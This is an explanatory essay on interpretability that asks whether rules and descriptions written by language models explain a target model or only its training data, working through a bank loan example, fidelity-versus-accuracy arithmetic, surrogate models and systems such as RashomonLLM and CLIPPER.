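# Do explanations written by language models describe the model or only the data?

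## What an explanation written by a language model can be about

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples. Its developers choose the data and the training procedure, but they do not write the steps by which the finished model turns an input into an output. If the model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, they also cannot simply read the steps from those numbers. Interpretability is the field that studies what such models have learned and why they behave as they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers did much of the early work by hand, inspecting one neuron after another and reporting what each seemed to respond to.

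Language models now do part of this work. They write rules that imitate another model, name its internal parts in English, translate its internal states into sentences, and run experiments on it and report the results. We call the model under study the target model, f, and the language model that writes about it the explainer. The explainer is sometimes a copy of the target model. An explanation may describe the target model or the data behind it, and the wording often doesn't show which.

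### A loan classifier and three things to describe

Suppose a bank has records of 100 past borrowers, with each borrower's income, postcode and whether they repaid. Everyone with a high income repaid and nobody with a low income did, so income perfectly predicts the label y (the correct answer in the data). The bank trains a classifier on these records, but the classifier comes to rely on postcode. It approves applicants from the north of the city and refuses those from the south, which mostly works because the north is richer.

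| Postcode | Income | Borrowers | Label | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | High | 45 | Repaid | Approve |
| North | Low | 5 | Defaulted | Approve |
| South | High | 5 | Repaid | Refuse |
| South | Low | 45 | Defaulted | Refuse |

An explainer writes, "The model approves applicants with a high income." This sentence perfectly describes the link between inputs and labels in the data. It also describes the classifier's input-output behaviour correctly for 90 borrowers, but not for the ten whose income and postcode indicate different decisions. It is false as a description of the computation inside the classifier, which does not use income.

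Two models can also behave identically but compute their outputs differently. One classifier might approve applicants whose postcodes are on a list of northern postcodes. Another might estimate a typical house price from the postcode and approve anyone above a cut-off. If the estimates for all northern postcodes are above the cut-off and those for all southern ones are below it, the two classifiers give the same output for every applicant in the city. Querying them with existing postcodes can't distinguish them, but a new postcode or an inspection of their internal computation could.

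The distinction between explaining the model and explaining the data is older than explanations by language models. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found it in Shapley values, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the input variables. The method has to estimate what the model would output if only some of the variables were known. One version fills in the unknown variables with values that are likely given the known ones, which keeps the correlations in the data; another version breaks those correlations. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and left out body mass index. The version that keeps correlations still gave body mass index credit, because it correlates with variables the model uses, while the other version gave it none.

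They then tried both versions on real loan records. For each applicant, they ranked the variables by how much credit each version gave them, then reset up to ten of them to their averages in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much further under the version that breaks correlations, so a refused applicant would want that one. But when the task was to find which 40 of 1,000 genes were behind a simulated drug response, the version that keeps correlations found more of them. Describing the data is a mistake only when somebody reads the result as a description of the model.

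An explanation can also describe a model accurately without holding for new data. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra query models trained on data from patients in a stroke trial and list every relationship in the models that a doctor would not expect. Of 601 such relationships, 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs of variables. To count as holding, a relationship needed the right sign and a 95% interval that excluded zero, so some weak but real relationships will have failed the test. Even so, the result is consistent with Liu and Yang's warning that a model may have learned noise, which an accurate account of the model will include.

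### Task accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

Some explanations are precise enough to give an output g(x) for every input x. Call such an explanation a rule. Its task accuracy is the share of inputs on which its output equals the label, and its fidelity is the share on which its output equals the target model's:

task accuracy = P[g(x) = y]

fidelity = P[g(x) = f(x)]

The rule "approve if income is high" has a task accuracy of 100% and a fidelity of 90%, while "approve if the postcode is northern" has a task accuracy of 90% and a fidelity of 100%. Choosing the rule with the higher task accuracy therefore gives the wrong description of this classifier. The ten borrowers on whom the classifier and the label differ form the disagreement set, and the income rule matches the classifier on none of them. In general, a rule's task accuracy and fidelity are related by simple arithmetic.

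When the target model outputs a number instead of a verdict, a correlation-like measure can replace the share of matches. Liu and Yang report that the rules their explainer wrote accounted for an average of 97.6% of the variance in the clinical models' outputs. They call this "faithfulness", but by the definitions here it is fidelity. The vocabulary is inconsistent across the field, so readers have to check what each paper measured.

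Fidelity also depends on which inputs are compared. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, distinguishes agreement on a finite set of points from full equivalence, where the rule and the model agree on every input in the domain. The income rule and the postcode rule both have perfect fidelity on the 90 borrowers whose income matches their neighbourhood.

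High fidelity can even arise because two models both tend to match the correct label. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared how strongly different language models favoured "true" over "false" on questions about short passages. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the squared correlation was 0.66 over all questions. Among questions with the same correct answer, it dropped to 0.42 for one answer and 0.35 for the other, so much of the apparent similarity between the two models came from both tending to be right.

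Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the computation that produces the target model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found no agreed formal definition and set out the assumptions behind existing tests. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, fidelity is a fair test of faithfulness, but the two postcode classifiers above are a counterexample to it.

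Researchers have deliberately built models that give the same answer for different reasons. In an example from *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, by Zaman and Srivastava (2025), a model is asked how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The original model answers two because it counts the grape and the kiwifruit. A model edited to treat countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture also answers two, but it counts the countertop and the kiwifruit. Zaman and Srivastava used such pairs to test whether seven measures of faithfulness would prefer an explanation that fitted the edited model over one that did not. All seven often failed to beat a random choice. This is a poor result for the measures, although it depends on the models having reasoned from the altered facts, which the main experiments supplied in the prompt. The underlying reason, according to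 *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, is that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation is shorter than the thing it explains, so it must leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for asking how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs.

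### Plausibility

Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation, and it is separate from all of the above. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may well be worse off than with no explanation.

They also show how an explanation can pass a test of usefulness just by being plausible. In their example, a system explains its answer by highlighting words in a text, but it highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users will trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the silly ones, and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system arrived at its answers.

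Language models are unusually good at writing plausible explanations. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) attribute this to training on a vast range of human writing and then on human feedback, which together teach a model to produce the kind of reasoning that people accept. For example, an explainer could write the income rule without looking at the bank's classifier, because lenders do care about income and any language model has read that they do.

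### The parts of a network

To explain a computation, we need names for its parts. Most current language models are transformers, and the loan classifier could also be one, reading each application as text. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to them. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. They depend on the input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training.

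Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give other tokens and copies over a weighted mixture of their information. In the loan classifier, a head might move information about the postcode to the last position, where the model produces its verdict.

The rest of the layer works on one position at a time, and its middle stage consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, which is large for some inputs and near zero for others. A neuron would be easy to describe if its number were large exactly when the text contained a northern postcode. But many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, as Barez and colleagues explain, so researchers also study features, which are directions in the space of activations that seem to stand for one concept and are usually spread over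 many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that looks for such directions. It learns a large dictionary of them and rebuilds each activation h as a sum of only a few. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where z holds the strength of each feature, D turns those strengths back into an activation, and λ sets the price of using many features at once. What comes out is a set of directions without names. A person or a language model has to supply the names afterwards.

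An activation can also hold information that the model never uses. The application form states the applicant's income, so the classifier's activations may well contain it. Someone who decodes them could then truthfully report "high income" even if the verdict depends on the postcode. Barez and colleagues point out that several decoding methods recover what is present in an activation, which may differ from what the computation uses.

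### What the explainer gets to see

Language models write four main kinds of explanation, and it helps to know what evidence the explainer has in each case.

The evidence for a rule may consist only of labels. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) describes CLIPPER, a system in which a language model writes small classification programs from labelled examples. There is no target model, so these programs describe only the data. If the labels are replaced with a target model's outputs, the same sort of procedure produces a surrogate, which is a simpler model that people read in place of the original. The surrogate's rules are about the target model, but they can look identical to rules about the data.

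Unit descriptions are phrases attached to a single neuron or feature, such as "Python code that reads and writes files". The explainer is given passages that strongly activate the unit and produces a phrase for what they seem to share. Another language model then tries to predict the unit's activations from the phrase, and the phrase is scored on how accurate those predictions are. The evidence comes from the unit's activations, but the explainer receives it as text. If northern applicants are mostly well paid, the passages that activate a neuron for northern postcodes will mostly contain high salaries, and the explainer could easily label the neuron "high income".

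Methods that translate activations into words give the language model the activations themselves. Patchscopes, one such method, inserts an activation into a language model while it processes a suitable prompt, then lets the model continue in words. Other methods train a model, called a verbalizer, to do the translation. The activation gives the verbalizer something closer to direct evidence, but the verbalizer also draws on everything it learned about loans in training.

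Agents' reports are written by language models with experimental tools. An agent can choose its own inputs and, if it has access, read activations or change them and observe the output. Some agents can only send queries, but that would be enough to expose the loan classifier's income rule. The agent could submit an application, resubmit it with a different postcode, and then submit it again with a different income.

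### Why an auditor needs to know which it is

An auditor of the bank's classifier learns little from the 90 borrowers for whom income and postcode agree. The harm falls on the other ten. Five are refused because of where they live, though they would have repaid, and five get loans they cannot repay. Only these errors reveal the shortcut, and the income rule hides all ten. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-provided labels in any test of faithfulness, because an explanation has to account for a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones, and labels bias the test towards what the model should have done.

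A good model makes few mistakes, so an average over all inputs can hide how poorly an explanation matches the model on them. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, fitted compact rules to the predictions of six two-way text classifiers with task accuracies between 85.5% and 98.0%. Rules with 16 variables matched the classifiers on 88.8% of inputs on average. On the 281 test inputs where classifier and label differed, a rule that always gave the correct label would have matched none of the predictions. The fitted rules matched 66.2% of them, and comparable rules built from the literal words of the text matched 50.9%. The fitted rules therefore carried information about the classifiers' mistakes, but much less than the 88.8% average suggests.

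Liu and Yang went further and introduced the departures themselves. They altered 24 copies of their clinical models, for instance by lowering the predicted risk for one arbitrary group of patients, and ran the explainer three times on each copy without telling it that anything was wrong. The explainer queried the copies and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws, and 15% of the problems the explainer reported in checkable form were not in the model. But the planted flaws were not in the patient data, so even a perfect description of the patients would not have included them.

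## How choosing explanations by task accuracy favours the data

An explainer usually works in a loop. It reads some examples and proposes a rule, such as "approve if income is above £30,000". A program applies the rule to labelled cases and counts how many labels the rule gets right. If the rule beats the best one so far, the program keeps it and sends the explainer the cases the rule got wrong, so that the explainer can revise it. The loop ends when the score stops rising.

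None of these steps uses the target model. A loop like this searches for a rule that predicts the labels, so the result describes the model only as far as the model and the labels agree. On the bank's records, the loop would choose the income rule and drop the postcode rule. How far this can mislead depends on how many mistakes the rule and the model share, which task accuracy doesn't measure.

### Fidelity and shared errors

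When there are only two possible outputs, a rule and a model agree if both are right or both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to give. Let e_f be the model's error rate, e_g the rule's error rate, and o the share of all inputs on which both err. At least one of them errs on a share e_f + e_g − o, so both are right on the remaining 1 − e_f − e_g + o. Adding the share on which both are wrong gives

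fidelity = 1 − e_f − e_g + 2o

The error rates limit o. The shared errors cannot outnumber the errors of either the rule or the model, and if the two error rates add up to more than 1, some errors must coincide. Putting the largest and smallest possible o into the formula gives

|1 − e_f − e_g| ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |e_f − e_g|

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) derives the same bounds, in terms of accuracy, to compare image classifiers with people.

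Where fidelity falls between the bounds depends on whether the errors land on the same inputs. If they are independent, o is simply e_f × e_g. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula, in which ρ is the correlation between the two sets of errors:

o = e_f e_g + ρ √(e_f(1 − e_f)) √(e_g(1 − e_g))

They state it for false claims that two models both accept, but the algebra holds for any two error rates. In their example, the error rates are 10% and 5%, so independent errors would coincide on 0.5% of inputs, and the largest possible overlap is 5%. If a rule and a model with two possible outputs had these error rates, the rule's fidelity to the model would be 86% if their errors were independent, and could be anywhere from 85% to 95% in general.

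With three or more possible outputs, the rule and the model can both be wrong and still disagree. The term 2o then becomes o + s, where s is the share of inputs on which they give the same wrong answer.

### A thousand cases

Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 cases correctly, and an explainer proposes three rules. Rule A gives the correct label in every case. Rule B is correct on 880 cases, and its 120 errors include all 100 of the model's. Rule C is also correct on 880 cases but shares none of the model's errors.

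| Rule | Labels matched | Errors shared with the model | Agreement with the model, all cases | Agreement on the model's 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| B | 880 | 100 | 980 | 100 |
| C | 880 | 0 | 780 | 0 |

Choosing by task accuracy selects rule A, although rule B describes what the model does much better. It also gives no basis for choosing between B and C, which have the same task accuracy but differ by 20 percentage points in fidelity.

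The revision step adds to this bias toward the data. If the loop starts from rule B, it sends the explainer 120 cases to fix. On 20 of them the model is right, so fixing them brings the rule closer to both the model and the labels. On the other 100, rule B correctly reproduces the model's mistake, so each fix raises task accuracy by one case and lowers fidelity by one. An explainer that fixes all 120 ends up with rule A, and agreement with the model drops from 980 cases to 900.

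This conflict between task accuracy and fidelity is easy to miss early in a search. A crude first rule makes most of its errors on cases that the model gets right, so fixing them improves both measures. Once the main errors left are ones the model also makes, fixing them raises task accuracy but lowers fidelity.

The problem is older than language models. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, traces it to a 2004 paper by Zhou, who called it the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. When a model gets an input wrong, a rule can't match both the model and the correct label. Bewley also recalls an experiment with decision trees trained to imitate car-driving policies. The largest trees imitated the policies with more than 99.9% accuracy on unseen test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes, so choosing a tree by how well it drove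 would have meant choosing a less faithful copy of the policy.

### What to compare fidelity with

A fidelity of 90% sounds high. But if the model is right 90% of the time, someone who knows the correct answers and nothing about the model can reach 90% by stating the label. The model's own accuracy is therefore the natural baseline, because it is what a perfect description of the labels would score. Subtracting it from the formula for fidelity leaves

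fidelity − (1 − e_f) = 2o − e_g

So a two-class rule beats the baseline only if the model shares more than half of the rule's errors. The model shares 100 of Rule B's 120 errors, so Rule B beats the baseline by eight points.

Many fidelity figures that look good fail this test. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates that two observers who are each right 95% of the time, and err independently, will be right or wrong together on 90.5% of cases. With two classes, a rule can therefore reach 90.5% fidelity without containing any information about which inputs the model gets wrong. Predicting the correct label every time would do better, matching the model on 95% of cases. The average fidelity of Gao and colleagues' compact text rules is also within the range of the classifiers' task accuracies, so it doesn't show by itself that the rules captured anything beyond the labels, though the separate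 figure for the classifiers' mistakes does.

Another option is to correct for chance. Geirhos and colleagues use Cohen's κ, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent errors:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Rule A gets a κ of 0, rule B about 0.90 and rule C about −0.12, which seems a fair summary of the three. Geirhos and colleagues compared image classifiers with people in this way and found a κ close to zero on two of three sets of altered images, even though the classifiers were highly consistent with one another. But *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that κ cannot be high when the two accuracies are very different, and that it is undefined when neither makes errors. Short rules are often less accurate than the models they describe, so a low κ may be partly due to the rule being short.

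It is simpler to report fidelity separately on the disagreement set, which here means the inputs the model gets wrong. With two classes, the rule's fidelity there is o / e_f. Geirhos and colleagues make the underlying point that the few errors of two accurate systems are the most informative cases for comparing them. Fidelity on the remaining inputs is also needed, because a rule that always gives the opposite of the label matches all of the model's errors but none of its correct answers.

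If the explainer and the target model are both language models, the explainer may reproduce some of the target's errors because they share misconceptions, without having learned anything about the target. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 between the errors of pairs of open-weight language models judging the same false claims. To rule this out, an evaluator could first ask the explainer for its own answers and count how many of the target's errors they already contain.

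### More candidates, and telling names

Language models write rules quickly, so a loop may try hundreds. Trying more rules can only raise the best task accuracy found, but once a rule is more accurate than the model, further accuracy lowers the maximum fidelity it can have. For the model that is right on 90% of cases, a rule with 95% task accuracy can have at most 95% fidelity, and one with 99% can have at most 91%. Rule B might win in a small pool because no other rule there is more accurate, but a larger pool is more likely to contain a more accurate rule like A.

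Choosing the highest-scoring rule from a large pool also favours rules that scored well by luck. Suppose 200 rules each have a true task accuracy of 80% and make independent errors. On 100 labelled cases, the highest-scoring rule will appear to be about 90% accurate. Researchers routinely guard against this by scoring that rule again on new labelled cases. This removes the inflated score, but it still measures how well the rule predicts the labels, not how well it describes the model.

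The explainer may also be able to guess the answer from the features' names before it sees any data. *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five language models predicted numbers in 20 scientific datasets, with and without the variable names. It scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The names raised the median R² by 0.343 when the models were given five examples, but by only 0.04 when they were given 100. Attaching the names to the wrong columns removed nearly all of the benefit.

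One of their experiments is close to the bank's problem. Two inputs had the same value in every example, so only their names indicated which input did what. The language models' predictions followed the names, and when Ma and colleagues swapped the two names, the predicted relation reversed. As they added examples that contradicted the names, the predictions moved towards the examples. Income and postcode predict the same outcome for 90 of the bank's borrowers, so those cases would do little to shift an explainer that starts from the assumption that lenders use income. The other ten could shift it, but only if it sees the classifier's decisions on them, because their labels support the income rule.

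Feature names matter more on some datasets than on others. *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* (2026) found that real names greatly improved a language model's choice of features on a Parkinson's disease dataset but made almost no difference on one about students dropping out. Conventional statistical methods still did better overall. The names contribute knowledge about the world, such as which borrowers tend to repay. That knowledge helps predict the labels, but it helps predict a model's outputs only where the model has learned the same thing.

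### RashomonLLM

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) describes RashomonLLM, which runs this kind of loop with three language-model agents. It is named after the "Rashomon set", the many different models that fit the same data almost equally well.

The explanation agent reads labelled records, with a random 20% of the features hidden, and writes a short numbered list of conditional rules. The prediction agent receives these rules and a batch of records, with instructions to predict strictly from the rules. The reflection agent receives the records that were predicted wrongly, with their true labels, and rewrites the rules to correct the errors. The cycle repeats until the prediction error settles. Li runs it from 50 differently worded starting prompts, splits the resulting explanations into single claims, and keeps the claims that appear in more than half of the explanations.

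RashomonLLM predicts well. It was 92.1% accurate at predicting which customers left a bank, compared with 90.2% for the winning entry in a public competition on the same task. It was 77.1% accurate at predicting clicks on a Chinese live-streaming platform, compared with 76.1% for the best specialised systems. The content of the explanation seems to matter, because replacing it with irrelevant text of the same length reduced the accuracy on clicks to 71.1%.

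None of the three agents sees the outputs of a separate model that somebody wants explained. Li uses "faithfulness" and "fidelity" interchangeably to mean how well an explanation reflects "the true feature–outcome relationships in the data". This is a sensible goal for a bank that wants to know why customers leave. Chen and colleagues had the same goal in their gene example, where they preferred to spread credit over correlated genes because many different models could represent the same biology. But Li also lists the fitted model as the primary thing that each run explains, and concludes that the explanations are "faithful to the model", which the definition doesn't support.

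Li's test on simulated credit scores shows the difference between describing a model and describing the data. A known formula with four features produces the scores. RashomonLLM's ranking of the features had a correlation of 0.97 with the true ranking. SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, had a correlation of 0.71 when applied to black-box models trained on the data. But those models differed from the formula and from each other. The formula gives credit utilisation slightly more importance than missed payments, while SHAP gave the reverse order for one of the neural networks. If that network does rely more on missed payments, SHAP described it correctly but scored lower as a result.

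Li's main test on real data has a similar bias. It removes the feature that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far a predictor's task performance falls. If a feature only ever causes a model to make mistakes, removing it would improve performance, so an explanation that correctly ranked it highest would score badly.

The reflection step in the live-streaming experiment shows this effect. The first explanation was that people with expensive phones were more likely to click. After this led to errors, the reflection agent dropped the phone requirement, and accuracy on a validation sample rose from 66.8% to 74.7%. That was the right revision for understanding viewers. But if the platform already had a recommender that wrongly favoured expensive phones, and an auditor used the same loop to explain it, the loop would delete the one sentence the auditor needed. The majority vote over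 50 runs would probably delete it too, since the vote is designed to remove whatever is peculiar to a single fit.

### Does an explanation have to help prediction?

Li argues for tying explanations to prediction because, if an explanation doesn't help predict outcomes, nobody can verify that it reveals the true patterns in the data, and it is only a story that fits what we have already seen.

This claim is somewhat persuasive for data, because many rules fit old records by luck and predicting new records is a good way to catch them. It doesn't apply to models, because a model can be queried. "The classifier refuses applicants from the south" does not help predict who will repay once we know everyone's income. An auditor can still check it by querying the classifier, just as Liu and Yang used their explainer to find planted flaws that were not in the patient data.

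There is also a question about the opposite direction, which is whether an explanation that does help prediction must be true. Li proves that a true explanation is useful. Let d be the distance between an explanation and the true one, and B the largest possible loss. Provided that a small d keeps the data distribution implied by the explanation close to the real one, the best model built on that distribution has an excess error of at most

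2B √(½ φ(d))

where φ is an increasing function that is zero when d is zero. A small experiment fits this. GPT-4o's typical error in predicting the simulated credit scores was 5.97 points with no explanation, 3.36 with a slightly corrupted version of the true one, and 0.81 with the true one.

But a loop that selects explanations by accuracy depends on the converse, that useful explanations are true. Li assumes this instead of proving it, on the grounds that a badly unfaithful explanation cannot produce a nearly optimal predictor by accident. If "unfaithful" means unfaithful to a target model, the bank's income rule is a counterexample. Even if it means unfaithful to the data, the assumption is hard to reconcile with Li's starting point, that equally accurate models can come with different explanations. Both can hold only if those explanations are all fairly close to the truth.

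Li also removed parts of the system to see what they contributed. These are the results for the bank customers:

| Version | Accuracy | Performance lost when the top feature is removed (higher is better) | Change when supposedly unimportant features are altered (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92.1% | 0.0386 | 0.0245 |
| Without reflection | 83.8% | 0.0101 | 0.0306 |
| Single pass, no iteration | 73.6% | 0.0319 | 0.0538 |
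| Prediction only, no explanation | 90.3% | – | – |

The full system is best on every measure, which supports Li. But the version without reflection was ten points more accurate than the single pass, yet did much worse when its top feature was removed and better when unimportant features were altered. The same reversal appears in Li's results for transplant patients. So higher accuracy did not reliably bring better explanations, even by the measures Li chose.

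The last row shows that the language model was 90.3% accurate on the bank customers with no explanation, so it may not follow the rules closely when it has them. It doesn't ignore them entirely, because the unrevised rules lowered its accuracy to 83.8%. One could test how closely it follows them by applying the written rules mechanically and counting how often the prediction agent gives the same answer.

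*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) did something close to this. It took language models' explanations of their own predictions, drew the decision boundary that each explanation implied, and compared it with the predictions and the data. Sometimes all three matched, but often they did not. RashomonLLM's prediction agent gets its rules in advance, which should help its predictions match them, but Li measures changes in task performance, which cannot show how closely the agent follows the rules.

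### When the rules are the classifier

CLIPPER, the program-writing system in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, also selects rules by their accuracy on labels, which is the right choice in its case.

In each round, CLIPPER shows a language model up to 100 labelled examples, chosen with a preference for those that the existing rules handle badly. The language model writes one rule as a short piece of Python code, and CLIPPER runs it on the whole training set. If the rule is good enough to keep, it receives a weight

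α = ½ log((p + ε) / (q + ε))

where p and q are the total weights of the positive and negative examples that the rule covers, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. To classify a new case, the program adds the weights of the rules that apply to a default score and checks whether the total is positive. It doesn't consult a language model at this stage.

The rules are therefore the whole classifier. In the earlier notation, f and g are the same function, so e_f, e_g and o are equal and the formula gives a fidelity of exactly 1, however accurate the rules are. That leaves task accuracy as the thing to improve. The rule sets are also short enough to read, with medians of 4.5 to 13.5 rules across versions and training sizes.

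They also predict reasonably well. With 1,200 training examples on seven tabular datasets, CLIPPER had an error rate of 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for a conventional search limited to samples of the same size. With 2,000 examples and no limit on the sample, the conventional search did better. On spam and product reviews, CLIPPER did clearly better, with an error rate of 16.4% against 26.0% at 750 examples.

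Background knowledge makes CLIPPER's classifier slightly more accurate. Replacing all the names in the tabular data with meaningless codes raised the error rate from 22.7% to 23.8%. Such knowledge is a source of false explanations when an explainer describes somebody else's model, but CLIPPER's code still specifies exactly what its classifier does.

Bewley, following Zhou, argues that researchers have to choose between accuracy on the task and fidelity to the model. If they plan to replace a black box with readable rules, they should optimise for accuracy and use the black box, at most, to help produce those rules. If the black box will stay in use and the rules are meant to explain it, they should optimise for fidelity, and a rule that outperforms the model is a problem because it may hide the model's limitations. Fidelity is just as misleading when the aim is to predict. Eshbaugh (2025),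 in *Faithful to What?*, built simple surrogates that closely matched the outputs of neural networks, but in several cases they predicted the real outcomes worse than linear models trained directly on the data.

The bank could reasonably take CLIPPER's approach. If it scrapped its classifier and approved everyone with a high income, the income rule would describe its decisions completely and correctly.

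## Rules that imitate a model, and what their fidelity shows

If the bank keeps its classifier, an auditor needs a surrogate, which is a rule fitted to the classifier's outputs and judged by its fidelity, or how often it matches them. But a rule can match every output and still give the wrong reason for all of them.

### Building a surrogate

A researcher collects or generates some inputs, runs the target model on each, and records the outputs. They then fit a simple model to these pairs, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum of a few variables. Finally, they run both models on n new inputs and report how often the outputs match:

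global fidelity = (1/n) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

Here 1[...] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Craven and Shavlik used this approach in 1995 to extract decision trees from trained neural networks.

LIME, a method from 2016, explains one prediction at a time instead. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe the recipe that LIME shares with several later methods. It generates inputs z₁, z₂ and so on near the input x, gets the target model's output for each, optionally gives each a weight wᵢ that is larger the closer it is to x, and fits a simple model to the result. The matching measure is

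local fidelity at x = Σ wᵢ 1[g(zᵢ) = f(zᵢ)] / Σ wᵢ

Working locally helps because a complicated boundary between "approve" and "refuse" may look almost straight close up, so a simple rule can follow it. But it reduces coverage, the size of the region where the rule is supposed to hold. A rule for a single applicant can be very short and perfectly accurate but useless for anyone else. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on evaluating explanations and lists simplicity, fidelity and coverage as separate goals. A fidelity figure therefore means little without the length of the rule and the region it covers.

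The choice of region can even reverse an explanation. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then explained its output at one point with linear surrogates fitted inside circles of different sizes. The first feature's weight was positive in the largest circle but negative in the smaller ones, where fidelity was higher.

### Must a simpler rule be wrong somewhere?

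Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a person who receives an explanation can't know whether theirs is one of the wrong ones. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read directly. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this as a rule that nobody should deploy a black box for such decisions unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

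Part of this argument is easy to answer. An auditor can run the rule and the model on the same applicant and see whether they agree, and so can find out which tenth of cases the rule gets wrong. A rule with a few known exceptions can still be informative, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

A large network can also compute something simple. If the bank's classifier were a neural network with millions of weights, the rule "approve if the postcode is northern" could still match it exactly. Rudin says that the original model would then be interpretable. But somebody would have to extract the rule to find that out.

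The accuracy we would lose by following Rudin's advice depends on the task. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict re-arrest, uses more than 130 factors, and Rudin reports that three short rules using only age and past crimes are equally accurate. Matching a complex model's accuracy with rules seems harder for text. On toxic comments, the 16-variable rules of Gao and colleagues had a task accuracy of 84.3%, compared with 85.5% for the classifier they imitated, but on sarcastic headlines the rules' accuracy was only 73.8%, compared with 88.8%.

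Rudin's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that a surrogate may perform almost identically to a model but use completely different features. Comparing their outputs case by case will not reveal this.

### Two features that always coincide

Suppose the bank has a northern and a southern branch, and every past borrower applied at the nearer one. The classifier bases its decisions on the postcode. An explainer studies those decisions and writes, "The model approves applications made at the northern branch."

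| Postcode | Branch | Borrowers | Classifier (reads postcode) | Rule (uses branch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | 50 | Approve | Approve |
| South | South | 50 | Refuse | Refuse |
| North | South | 0 | Approve | Refuse |
| South | North | 0 | Refuse | Approve |

The rule's fidelity on the records is 100%, and would stay there with a million more records of the same kind, but the rule is false. The classifier will still refuse a southern applicant who follows the rule's implied advice and applies at the northern branch. If the bank closes the northern branch and everyone applies at the southern one, the rule will predict that the classifier refuses everybody, and its fidelity will fall to 50% if half the applicants are northern.

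Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead. In their example, two input numbers are always equal. The model outputs 1 when the second number is at least zero, and the explanation outputs 1 when the first is at least zero.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, by Chen and colleagues, compares two versions of Shapley values, which treat this case differently. With approval as 1 and refusal as 0, the average output is 0.5 and a northern borrower's output is 1, so the two features have to share the difference of 0.5. In the version that keeps correlations, learning either the postcode or the branch raises the expected output to 1, and learning the other then adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders in which the features could be learned gives each one 0.25. In the version that breaks correlations, learning the branch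 gives no information about the postcode, so the expected output stays at 0.5. The postcode gets the full 0.5 and the branch gets nothing, which is correct for this classifier.

The second version gets this right by running the classifier on applications that are not in the records, such as one with a northern postcode at the southern branch. The same method can test a surrogate, and one such made-up application is enough to refute the branch rule. The problem is therefore measuring fidelity only on recorded data, not surrogates themselves. However, somebody has to suspect the right pair of features, and a model's output on a combination absent from its training data may not reflect how it treats ordinary cases. If no sensible input separates the two features, the remaining option is to change the model's internal state.

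When features coincide, a language model is unlikely to choose between them at random. Ma and colleagues found that predictions follow the features' names in such cases, so an explainer would probably pick whichever feature sounds like the better reason.

### Hiding a feature, and inventing one

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias. According to Rudin, ProPublica had fitted a linear model to COMPAS that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin thinks this doesn't follow, because COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. In that case, the linear model would have used race where COMPAS did not.

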